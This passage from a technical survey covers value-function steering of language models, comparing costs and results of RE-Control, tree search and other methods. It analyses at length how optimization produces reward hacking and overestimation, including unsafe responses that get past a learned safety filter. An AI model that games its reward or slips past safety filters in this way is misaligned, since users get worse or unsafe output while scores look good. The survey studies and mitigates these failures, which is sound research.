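With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so RE-Control's one-point lead over token steering could easily be due to chance. RE-Control's speed is the more important result. The prompt alone, without a value function, achieved almost half of RE-Control's improvement.

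The running times probably exaggerate the difference between the methods. Scoring ten candidates should take about 11 times as much computation as unsteered generation, but token steering took 54 times as long. Kong and colleagues ran RE-Control on 30 prompts at a time and used the published ARGS code for the token methods, so differences in batching may explain part of the gap.

On Falcon-7B, RE-Control raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.3% to 58.0%, compared with 49.6% for token steering. However, token steering had the higher average reward, at 4.397, while RE-Control's 3.512 was barely above the unsteered model's 3.439. Kong and colleagues suggest that token steering overoptimized the reward.

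### Tree search with a PPO critic

Liu and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search to look several tokens ahead, whereas the other methods commit to each token, block or edit immediately. They steer a PPO-trained model with its own critic, which learned to predict that model's return, including the remaining KL penalties.

To choose one token, the method builds a tree in which every node is a prefix, and runs S simulations. Each simulation has four stages:

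1. Select: starting from the current prefix s, move to the next token a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

   and repeat until the path reaches an unexplored prefix.

2. Expand: add the k likeliest next tokens after that prefix to the tree.
3. Evaluate: have the critic predict the prefix's value, or use the actual reward if the response is finished.
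4. Back up: update the average values and visit counts along the path.

Q is the current estimate of the value after token a, p is the language model's probability for it, and the two Ns count visits to the prefix and to the token. The constant c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1, and the search has visited B eight times, A once and their shared prefix ten times. B scores 2.0 + 0.4 × √10/9 = 2.14, and A scores 1.5 + 0.6 × √10/2 = 2.45. The next simulation therefore explores A, although B has the higher estimated value.

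After the last simulation, the method samples the next token in proportion to its visit count or a power of that count. Standard tree search gives new branches a value of zero, but PPO critics can produce values in the tens, so unexplored branches seemed far worse than explored ones and the search rarely tried them. Liu and colleagues solved this by starting each branch at the critic's value for its parent prefix.

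The search worked best on sentiment. It continued negative prompts positively in 86.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the PPO model alone. Raters who compared the texts found the search's version closer to the desired sentiment 49% of the time and the PPO model's 27%. But when the target was negative sentiment, they more often found the PPO model's text fluent (44% to 34%) and relevant to the prompt (50% to 30%).

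Best-of-50 reached only 51.5% on the positive task, but Liu and colleagues used an unusually weak version of the method, in which the critic rather than the reward model chose the best response. If about half of all samples are positive, a set of 50 will usually include several successes, and a good judge of sentiment would find one. This suggests that the critic was poor at ranking finished texts, so the result doesn't show that tree search beats ordinary best-of-K.

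For a helpful and harmless chatbot, the gains were much smaller. The average reward rose from 1.718 to 1.753, and the win rate in human evaluation rose by 5 points. When the reward model replaced the critic in the search, the average reward was 1.700, slightly worse than with no search. This result supports using a model that learned from partial responses. A simpler method, which sampled from the top candidates using the critic's values alone, averaged 0.895, but it ignored the language model's own probabilities, so it wasn't a fair test of token reweighting.

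### What each method costs

The table estimates the computation per token of the final response, measured in runs of the base model. Here c now stands for the computation needed to run the scorer once, in the same unit, and the examples assume the two models are the same size (c = 1).

| Method | Cost per token | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1 | 1 |
| Token reweighting | 1 + kc | 21 with k = 20 |
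| Blockwise selection | K(1 + c) | 12 with K = 6 |
| RE-Control | 1 plus n updates of a small network | about 1.3 with n = 30 |
| Tree search | about 2S | 100 with S = 50 |
| Best-of-K | K(1 + c) | 100 with K = 50 |

The estimate for RE-Control assumes a value network of about 34 million parameters, the size of three layers with a width of 4,096. Kong and colleagues found that RE-Control took 1.4 times as long as unsteered generation. Tree search can reuse the part of the tree below the chosen token, so it needs somewhat less computation than the estimated 2S. However, its simulations depend on each other, whereas best-of-K and blockwise selection can generate their candidates in parallel.

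The figures in the table also account for the compute saving that Han and colleagues claim on summaries. Their value function was as large as the 7-billion-parameter base model, so token reweighting with k = 20 takes 21 units of compute. Best-of-128 used a reward model with 780 million parameters and takes 128 × 1.11, or about 142 units, which is 6.8 times as much.

Using a smaller value function further reduces the computation needed for token reweighting. Han and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 1-billion-parameter value function. With 20 candidates, this would reduce the computation per token from the equivalent of 21 forward passes of the 7-billion-parameter model to about 4. The steered model did worse than it did with the larger value function but still beat the unsteered model in 68% of comparisons.

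### Using a value function with another base model

Mudgal and colleagues trained a value function for PaLM 2-XXS, then used it for blockwise selection with other models without further training. It matched best-of-K on response length with PaLM 2-S and on helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XS, although it had fallen short of best-of-K on helpfulness and harmlessness with PaLM 2-XXS itself. A value function predicts the scores of one model's continuations, so its predictions should be less accurate when another model generates the text, but these comparisons are probably too imprecise to reveal a modest loss of accuracy.

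The transfer is less surprising because blockwise selection uses only the order of the predictions. If a stronger model's continuations score one point higher for every candidate, the predictions are all one point too low, but their order stays the same. Transfer should fail when the two models continue the same opening differently. For instance, if the original model tends to follow a blunt first sentence with insults and the new one follows it with useful advice, selection will wrongly reject blunt openings. The PaLM 2 models belong to one family and probably continue most texts in similar ways, so these tests provide little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

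Mudgal and colleagues also applied the value function to a version of the model retrained with DPO. At a total KL divergence of about 5, half of it from DPO, the combination needed K = 8 to match blockwise selection without DPO at K = 32. But with K = 4, the combination only tied with best-of-K on the same DPO model.

The failure of Wang and colleagues' value functions with Llama3-8B-Instruct suggests that new prompts can be a harder test than new models. Han and colleagues had better results with a value function trained on HH-RLHF dialogue. It raised the score from 3.38 to 4.29, compared with 3.91 for DPO, on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation on subjects from maths to the humanities. RE-Control is the least portable of the methods because its value function takes one model's hidden states as input, and these mean something different in another model.

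### Combining several objectives

If a reward is a weighted sum of several scores, its expected value is the same weighted sum of the scores' expected values. Developers can therefore train one value function per objective and choose the weights when they generate text. Mudgal and colleagues tried this after noticing that steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made responses longer. Adding a length penalty kept the length constant but lowered the win rate, so some of the original gain had depended on longer answers.

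Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *MAVIS*, use a small value model for each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and reweight the top k tokens by

$$\pi(z\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\eta\sum_m w_m Q_m(s,z)\Big)$$

where s is the prefix, Q_m is the predicted value for objective m, w_m is the weight the user gives it, and η plays the role of β. They also train the value models in rounds, because a value function for the unsteered base model doesn't account for later steering. Carleton and colleagues sample new responses from the steered model, branch them at random points, and train each value model on the average scores of the branches. The next round starts from the improved model. An optional penalty in the training targets limits how far the model moves from the base.

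Each round provably improves the steered model if the values are exact and the process runs over an infinite horizon with discounting. Real value models are approximate and real responses are finite, so the proof supports the approach but does not guarantee improvement in practice. The experiments measured how much of one objective a method has to give up to gain more of another. The reported trade-offs are better than those of methods that retrain a model for each objective and merge the results, and better than those of PARM, which trains a single token-level reward model that takes the user's weights as an input.

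A weighted sum of the values is no longer exact once the values account for future steering. Suppose a prefix is equally likely to lead to a response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness or to one with the scores reversed. With equal weights, both responses have a combined score of 2, so the correct value is 2. But steering for either objective alone could usually reach its score of 4, and the soft value for each is 3.3 when η = 1, which makes their weighted sum 3.3 as well. The weighted sum overrates the prefix by 1.3 because it combines two outcomes that never occur in the same response.

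### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Most tokens leave little to decide, so steering every one of them wastes computation. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply the value function only where the base model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_z \pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\log\pi_{\text{base}}(z\mid x,y_{\le t})$$

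and leave the base model's choice alone when H is below a threshold. In the example with A and B, the entropy is 0.67. If the base model gave A 98% and B 2%, it would be 0.10. The same learned values with λ = 2 would then raise B only from 2% to 5%, compared with a rise from 40% to 64% in the original example. Skipping tokens of this kind changes little, and checking the entropy is almost free because the base model has already computed the probabilities.

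Hu and colleagues found this entropy-based rule more reliable than steering at random positions, steering only the opening tokens, or steering where the model's attention reached far back in the text. They report that steering 20% to 80% of tokens best balanced quality and computation, and that steering as few as 20% could make Qwen3 base models match or beat the developers' own instruction-trained versions. Combined with best-of-K, the method needed a sixth to a third as many passes through the language model for the same quality.

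They also changed the loss to compare only the average prediction over the whole response with the final score, whereas the direct method compares the prediction for every prefix with that score. The table shows average rewards when they steered every token of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 prompts from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and 100 from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Method | HEx-PHI | AlpacaEval |
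|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| ARGS | −3.51 | −9.57 |
| Transfer-Q | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Value function, direct loss | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Value function, average loss | 16.25 | 5.53 |

The average loss did best on both, and again with Llama-3.2-1B. Hu and colleagues found that the direct loss gave nearly the same value to every token after the opening, which provided little guidance for generation. But the average loss doesn't determine the values of individual prefixes. If a response has a score of 2, predicting 0 and 4 for two prefixes fits as well as predicting 2 for both. The training texts also came from existing datasets, not from the base model, so neither version is strictly the base model's value function.

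Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the training data, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave the final scores. Using a second reward model is a better check than reusing the first, but the two belong to the same series and may share many of their mistakes. Human ratings would be needed to confirm that the responses improved by as much as the scores suggest.

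## How optimization exploits the errors

Steering looks for prefixes with high predicted values. Some of these prefixes lead to better responses, while others have high predictions only because of errors in the reward model or the value function. A method that searches harder finds more of both.

### Reward hacking and overestimation

Steering with a value function can fail in two ways. In reward hacking, the value function correctly predicts a high score, but the reward model gives that score to a response that doesn't deserve it. In overestimation, the value function predicts a high score, but the reward model scores the finished response low.

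The flattering opening in the business-plan example leads to reward hacking. The value function predicted 2.0, which matched the reward model's average score, but true quality averaged 1.0. If the value function had predicted 3.0 for the same prefix, overestimation would have added another point of error.

Three measurements, each compared with the unsteered model, can tell the two failures apart.

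| | Predicted value | Reward model's final score | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful steering | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Overestimation | Rises | Stays level or falls | Usually stays level or falls |

The final score is an imperfect check on the value function's prediction, because the value function predicts the score when the base model finishes the response. If steering continues, later choices can raise the score and hide an overestimate. For example, a prefix with a predicted value of 2.0 and a true value of 1.0 may still end in a response that scores 2.0. A cleaner test would apply Han and colleagues' validation test, which samples ten new completions per prefix, to prefixes that steering produced.

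The judge also has to be independent of the reward model. If both favour long answers, for instance, reward hacking through length will look like success.

### Selection bias

Even a value function that is right on average will overestimate the prefixes that steering selects. Suppose 32 candidate blocks all have a true value of 2.0, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of 32 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen block will have a predicted value of about 3.0 on average, which is about 1.0 too high.

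*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much.

| Number of blocks (K) | Average overestimate of the chosen block |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 |

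When the blocks differ in true value, part of the chosen block's advantage is real. If their true values have a standard deviation of 1.0, the highest of 32 predictions is on average 2.3 points above the mean, of which 1.85 points are real and 0.46 are error. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the highest prediction is on average 1.1 points above the mean, of which 0.15 points are real. Selection therefore achieves little when the candidates are nearly equal. This would help explain why Mudgal and colleagues got worse results with smaller blocks.

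Under these assumptions, the chosen block is on average at least as good as a random one. But choosing among 32 blocks can still increase the KL divergence from the base model by up to 2.5, whether the block was chosen for its true value or because of an error in the estimate.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the predictions are exact, except that one block in a thousand is overrated by 10 points. With K = 32, the chosen block is on average 2.0 points better than a random one. With K = 1,000, the advantage falls to about 1.4 points, because there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one overrated block, in which case an overrated block will be chosen.

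Whether overestimates add up over a response depends on how long each error lasts. If the errors are independent at every step, the chosen prefix is overrated by about 1 point after the fourth selection, the same as after the first, because each prediction is a new estimate of the final score. But suppose the value function overrates a confident tone. The tone stays in the text, and each selection can add more of it. If every error persists in this way, four selections will produce an overestimate of about 4 points.

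The same calculation applies to best-of-K sampling, where the errors come from the reward model. Selection bias here produces reward hacking, and the final score can't show this because it includes the error.

### Prefixes outside the training data

The calculation above assumes that the errors stay the same size throughout the response. Repeated selection tends to make them larger by leading to prefixes that the training data doesn't contain.

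A 128-token response consists of four 32-token blocks. With K = 32, each chosen block is typically in the top 3% by predicted value. The table shows how many of 100,000 responses sampled from the base model without selection would have such a block at every step so far, if the blocks were independent.

| Blocks selected so far | K = 6 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,667 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 98 |
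| 3 | 463 | 3 |
| 4 | 77 | 0.1 |

With K = 6, the dataset still has dozens of examples similar to the finished response, but with K = 32 it probably has none, so the value function has to extrapolate. Its errors on unfamiliar prefixes may be positive or negative, but selection keeps the prefixes with positive errors. Errors that average zero on the base model's text therefore may not average zero on steered text.

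The reward model can also misjudge responses unlike those it was trained on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong optimization pushes outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covers, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A steered response can therefore be unfamiliar to both networks, causing the value function to overestimate it and allowing reward hacking through the reward model.

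Rare tokens can cause overestimation in a single step, because among thousands of poorly trained outputs, some will have very high values by chance. This happened with a network that Han and colleagues trained with a separate output for each token. Results were similar when they considered up to about 2,000 of the most likely tokens at each step, but got worse when they considered more.

### What happened when RE-Control pushed too far

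RE-Control can move even further from its training data, because an edited hidden state may not correspond to any text. Kong and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates used in editing on 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, with Vicuna-7B as the base model. They measured the average reward, coherence (the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response) and diversity, which falls when a response repeats short sequences of words. The reward rose and then fell as the step size increased, and it rose, fell and rose again as the number of updates increased. Under excessive editing, coherence and diversity fell almost to zero, meaning that the output had become repetitive and had little to do with the prompt.

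Overestimation is a more likely explanation for the collapse than reward overoptimization, which is how Kong and colleagues interpret it. The edits were meant to raise the predicted value, and with large steps the reward model's score fell, whereas reward hacking would have kept it high. Kong and colleagues also suggest that large steps made the edits inaccurate, in which case even the predicted value may have fallen. A plot of the predicted values would settle this, but they report only reward, coherence and diversity for this test.

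If the output was already incoherent by the second rise in reward, the reward model was giving higher scores to broken text, which is reward hacking. Adding updates may therefore have caused overestimation first and reward hacking later.

Their results for Falcon-7B contain milder examples.

| Method | Average reward | GPT-4 win rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.439 | 42.3% | 0.705 |
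| Token steering | 4.397 | 49.6% | 0.648 |
| RE-Control | 3.512 | 58.0% | 0.699 |
| Prompt asking for helpful, polite answers | 4.010 | 52.3% | 0.746 |
| Prompt and token steering | 3.619 | 51.6% | 0.571 |
| Prompt and RE-Control | 4.083 | 62.6% | 0.741 |

Without the prompt, token steering earned a higher reward than RE-Control but a lower win rate. Overestimation alone can't explain this, because the reward model's score did rise. Some of the extra reward probably came from features that don't make GPT-4 prefer a response, which suggests reward hacking. But token steering beat the unsteered model by 7 points in win rate, so the result doesn't show that quality fell. With 300 prompts, the 8-point gap between the two steering methods is about twice its standard error.

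With the prompt, token steering lowered the reward from 4.010 to 3.619. The value function was supposed to predict this reward, so it appears to have overestimated it. The prompt changes how the base model writes, and the value function may have been less accurate on the new text. Steering with the value functions that failed with Llama3-8B-Instruct also lowered the score they had learned to predict.

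Reward and win rate can also diverge in the opposite direction. On Vicuna-7B, ARGS had a lower average reward than the unsteered model but a higher win rate. A gap between the two measures therefore does not by itself prove that a method exploited the reward model.

### The theory of reward hacking

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). As in the later experiment by Razin and colleagues, the scores of one reward model, called the gold reward model, stood in for true quality, and other reward models learned to imitate its preferences. Optimizing against an imitation, with either best-of-K or reinforcement learning, at first raised the gold score but eventually lowered it.

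Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under certain conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. They first replace each reward-model score with its percentile u among the base model's responses, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let θ be the strength of the optimization, such as K in best-of-K, and let p_θ(u) be the resulting probability density. The theorem requires that:

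- increasing θ shifts probability towards higher scores, so that for any θ₂ > θ₁ the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) rises with u;
- the derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ is continuous in u and rises with u;
- true quality is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-K meets the conditions on the density. Its density is K·uᴷ⁻¹, and the derivative of the log density with respect to K is 1/K + log u, which increases with u.

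Under the theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Only the second pattern is reward hacking as they define it, so the theorem's name overstates the result. The pattern depends on how true quality varies with the reward model's score.

For example, suppose true quality equals the percentile u, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless. The average true quality under best-of-K is then

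$$f(K)=\frac{K}{K+1}\,0.99^{\,K+1}$$

When the reward model picks the best of K responses, the expected true quality of the selected response rises from 0.49 with one response to a peak of 0.81 with nine or ten, then falls to 0.36 with 100. The reward model ranks 99% of responses perfectly relative to each other, but when K is large, the selected response mostly comes from the remaining 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested best-of-K with a gold reward model. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters each on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's preferences. In some runs they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as K increased, while in others selection only made it worse. These reward models were tiny by current standards, so the results are weak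 evidence of where true quality would peak with a stronger one.

The theorem is about a single selection among complete responses, so applying it to value functions is an inference. One round of blockwise selection has the same form if the predicted value replaces the reward model's score and the average quality of the base model's continuations replaces true quality. The theorem also covers exponential reweighting, so it should extend to a single token choice with weight exp(λV). But it doesn't cover a whole steered response, because each choice changes the prefixes from which later choices start. Over many steps, true quality could switch between rising and falling more than once.

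#### Errors and a weak KL penalty

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed in 2026 how reward errors and a weak KL penalty combine. Let π* be the best steered model for true quality q, let π_r be the best one for the reward model's score, and let ε be the reward model's error. At the same penalty β, the true quality lost by using the reward model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(q,\;\frac{\exp(q/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\exp(q/\beta)]}\left(1-\frac{\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)]}\right)\right)$$

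The covariance is over the base model's responses, and it is zero when the error is the same for all of them. Otherwise, the loss depends on exp(ε/β), which also inflates the probability of overrated responses.

Suppose 79% of the base model's responses have a true quality of 1 and 20% have a true quality of 3, and the reward model scores both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% have a true quality of 0, but the reward model gives them a score of 6. The table shows the exact solution for different penalties.

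| KL penalty β | Share of worthless responses | Average reward-model score | True quality | True quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1% | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 3% | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.17 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 40% | 3.77 | 1.39 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 5.84 | 0.14 | 2.86 |

Moderate optimization raises true quality, although it already makes the worthless responses more common. At β = 1 the gain has disappeared, and at β = 0.5 almost every response is worthless, yet the reward model's score rises throughout.

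Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, if the rewards are bounded, the loss is at most a constant times the standard deviation of true quality times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. A more accurate reward model therefore gives a better guarantee at a fixed penalty. But the constant depends on β, so a reward model that is accurate enough under a strong penalty may not be under a weak one.

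The accompanying experiments measured how much best-of-K and reinforcement learning increased reward, but didn't include value functions. The formula applies directly to steering with a perfect soft value, but it doesn't give the size of the loss when steering uses an expected value or an imperfect network.

### Does a frozen base model limit reward hacking?

One argument for value functions is that their training responses come from a base model that doesn't change. The dataset contains only exploits that the base model already produces, so the value function is unlikely to learn others. PPO, by contrast, keeps sampling from the model it is training to earn more reward, so it can find exploits in stages.

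Suppose an exploit requires two features that each appear in one in a thousand of the base model's responses. If they are independent, one in a million responses will contain both, and a dataset of 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including an example. But if the first feature alone earns extra reward, PPO will make it common. About one in a thousand new responses will then contain both, and PPO can reinforce the combination.

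The best evidence for the argument comes from a summarization test by Han and colleagues. They compared their value function method with PPO on three rewards, which measured whether a summary was supported by the source, captured the main ideas, and was concise. On the first two, the value function method achieved higher reward and a higher GPT-4 win rate against the unsteered model. On conciseness, PPO achieved higher reward but a significantly lower win rate. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking by PPO, and the result is consistent with that explanation because GPT-4 judged the summaries independently of the reward model.

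The result is weaker evidence for frozen sampling than it first appears, because PPO earned more reward and so may have optimized harder. Han and colleagues chose the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward, and an earlier checkpoint might have produced better summaries. They did, however, choose their own method's steering weight by the same criterion. A fairer test would compare the methods' win rates at equal reward.

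Direct comparisons between the two methods also cast doubt on the claim that PPO hacked the conciseness reward. GPT-4 preferred the value function method's summaries to PPO's in 64.8% of cases on source support, 59.3% on main ideas and 56.2% on conciseness, so PPO's disadvantage was smallest on conciseness. PPO may still have hacked that reward to some extent, but the damage was smaller than its disadvantage on the other two rewards, which had different causes.

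Best-of-K provides stronger evidence against the argument. It also samples from a frozen base model, yet true quality still rose and then fell in some of the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues. On safety and summarization tasks, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-K came close to the highest possible reward at every KL divergence they tested, while PPO fell well short. Because best-of-K comes so close to the best solution for a flawed reward, it is likely to reproduce much of that solution's reward hacking.

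In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) calculate how quickly a rare failure can become common. In their setting, a program samples N responses, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the safety model, and have higher rewards than any safe response. The program will return one of them about 63% of the time with N = 100 and 99% of the time with N = 500.

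A low average error doesn't prevent optimization from exploiting the errors. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with only two possible responses, where the unsafe one has probability p and the errors of both learned models shrink in proportion to √p. The chance of returning the unsafe response after drawing N samples is still 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.001 and an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the safety model's root-mean-square error is only 0.016, but drawing 3,000 samples returns the unsafe response 95% of the time. This doesn't contradict the upper limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved, because their limit holds for a fixed penalty, while here the optimization gets stronger as N grows.

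The two-response case is deliberately extreme, but Wachi and colleagues also report that in language model experiments, unsafe responses that passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate as N grew. Their theorems assume independent, complete responses and explicitly exclude tree search and other stepwise methods, so applying them to a whole response steered by a value function is an inference.

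The arithmetic for stepwise selection is similar. Suppose each sampled block has a 1% chance of containing an exploit that the value function rates above everything else. The exploit would appear in 4% of four-block responses from the base model, but in 72% of those produced by blockwise selection with K = 32, which samples 128 blocks per response. Token reweighting can have an even stronger effect. If the base model writes a token once in a thousand times, and the token's predicted value is 5 points above the alternatives, steering at λ = 2 raises its probability to 96%. Scoring only the 20 most likely tokens, as Han and colleagues did in their summarization tests, helps when the token falls outside that group.

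Steering can also combine exploits that never appear together in the data. In the example with two unusual features, a dataset of 100,000 responses contains about 100 examples of each. If the reward model overrates both features, the value function can learn to overrate each one separately, and steering can then produce a response with both.

Attempts to correct overestimation can weaken whatever protection a frozen base model provides. Q♯ and MAVIS collect new data from prefixes generated under steering, which makes their value functions more accurate on such text. But the new data will also contain more of the exploits that steering favours, and the value functions will get better at predicting the inflated scores the reward model gives them.

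A frozen base model therefore protects mainly against exploits that are too rare to appear in the data and that don't break down into more common parts. It protects much less against exploits that the value function has learned, because strong steering can make these common without changing the base model's weights.

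## Methods that limit the damage from a flawed reward model

The amount of harm from steering depends on the reward model's errors, the value function's prediction errors, and how strongly steering favours high predictions. The table shows which errors each method can reduce.

| Method | Reward model's errors | Value function's prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps and threshold shaping | Limit how much an overrated response can gain | Little effect |
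| Ensembles of reward models | Reduce errors that differ between the models, but not shared ones | No direct effect |
| Sampling again from the steered model | No effect | Reduces errors on prefixes that steering produces |
| Adding human preference pairs | Can correct mistakes that the pairs cover | Uncertain |
| Weaker steering | Errors remain but do less harm | Errors remain but do less harm |
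| Checkable answers | Remove most of them where a check exists | No direct effect |

### Changing the scores

#### Caps

The simplest change is to cap the scores, so that any score above a limit counts as the limit. Wang and colleagues tested this with ARGS, which uses no value function and applies the reward model directly to partial responses. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF at four steering strengths between 0.5 and 2.0. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the unsteered model's answers.

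At a strength of 0.5, there was no sign of reward hacking. At higher strengths without a cap, the average reward kept rising, but the win-tie rate (the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the steered answer as better or equal) fell below 40%. Caps of 2 and 5 lowered the reward but gave higher win-tie rates than uncapped steering at the larger strengths. With the cap of 2, no reward hacking appeared at any strength tested.

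A cap limits how much a scoring error can inflate a response's reward. In the earlier example, 1% of a prefix's continuations wrongly scored 10 and the rest correctly scored 1, and the best steered model at β = 1 wrote an overrated response 99% of the time. Capping scores at 2 reduces this to about 3%.

The disadvantage of a cap is that an excellent response scores no higher than an acceptable one. The unsteered model's finished responses averaged 2.76 under this reward model, so a cap of 2 is below a typical score. Partial responses may score lower, but whenever several candidate tokens exceed the cap, the choice between them depends only on the base model's probabilities. Some of the protection therefore probably came from steering less.

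For a value function, the cap applies to the scores of finished responses before training. When Wang and colleagues tried this with controlled decoding on SHP, the cap removed almost all of the gain in reward. The average reward was 2.96 with the cap, 3.10 with the original scores and 2.95 without steering. They didn't report GPT-4 ratings for the capped version, so it's unclear whether quality suffered too.

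#### Threshold shaping

Threshold shaping also limits the scores, but spreads them out within the limits. Wang and colleagues motivate it with the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. At β = 1, steering with these scores raises the neutral response's probability to only 23%. Scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, which increases the average value to the user from 1.23 to 1.69.

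They then ask which scores between 0 and a maximum B would give the user the highest average value after steering. They prove that the best choice is to give B to every response above a threshold m and 0 to every response below it. The threshold has to equal the average original score that the steered model achieves. Given M sampled responses to a prompt, with scores r₁ to r_M, the program estimates m by solving

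$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,(r_i-m)=0,\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}e^{B/\beta} & \text{if } r_i\ge m\\ 1 & \text{if } r_i<m\end{cases}$$

The left side falls steadily as m rises, so the equation has only one solution, which the program can find by repeatedly halving an interval. A strict threshold would treat nearly identical responses very differently, so the practical version uses the smooth curve Bσ(α(r − m)) described earlier.

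To relabel the dataset, the program computes m for each prompt from the stored scores, converts every score, and saves the new scores with the same responses. The value function then trains as before, here with CD-Q's bootstrapped targets. Relabelling adds no computation during generation.

Shaping doesn't correct the reward model's preference for flattery in the business-plan example. The eight responses to that prompt scored between 1.0 and 2.5. With B = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 2.08, and only one response, which opens with flattery, exceeds it. With α = 2, the average new score is 0.52 for the direct prefix and 0.93 for the flattering prefix. The gap narrows from 0.5 to 0.41, but the flattering prefix still ranks higher, even though it is worse. The theory shows how to steer towards the reward model's scores but not how to correct them, because it treats them as the user's real preferences.

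Limiting scores to between 0 and B restricts how much the reward model's errors can change the output. In the exact solution of the KL problem, such scores can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(B/β), and the KL divergence is at most B/β. With B/β = 2, the factor is at most 7.4, so an exploit that the base model writes 1% of the time can't appear more than about 7% of the time. But the settings that worked best in the experiments had B between 10 and 15. With β = 1 and B = 10, the factor could be as large as 22,000, so the limit protects against reward hacking only if β is also large. Token reweighting weakens the guarantee further because it can apply a factor of this kind at every token.

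Threshold shaping raised the average reward of controlled decoding on both HH-RLHF and SHP. GPT-4 rated its responses at least as good as those produced with the original scores in 69.0% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 64.0% on SHP. Wang and colleagues take such results as evidence that reward hacking didn't cause the gains. However, these percentages include ties, so they don't measure how often shaping improved a response. Two equally good methods that tied in a third of comparisons would each score 67%.

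In a more informative test, UltraRM-13B scored the training data for controlled decoding and a different reward model, Skywork-Llama, scored the steered responses. The average was −0.66 with threshold shaping and −0.97 with the original scores, so the improvement wasn't specific to UltraRM. The position of the threshold also mattered. On SHP, replacing m with the average of the sampled scores reduced the reward from 3.37 to 3.18.

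#### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles can correct some of the reward model's errors by combining the scores of several models. If one of five reward models overrates flattery by 1.0 and the others score it correctly, the average error is 0.2. In the business-plan example, the order of the prefixes is wrong only when the error exceeds 0.5, so averaging would restore the correct order. Averaging would also work if two of the five models shared the mistake, but not if three did.

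In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data to produce 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on validation data, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

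Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than models from different runs, and gave higher scores to each other's chosen responses. Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they cost much more to train. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than a single reward model.

The rule for combining scores matters too. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises responses the models disagree on. The minimum did worst overall. All of these rules except the mean need scores with a common zero point, which preference data don't provide, so they added a small penalty to the training loss to keep the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

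No rule for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models helps when all the models make the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that chatbots trained with ensembles still overused formulaic answer formats. Summaries still became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality.

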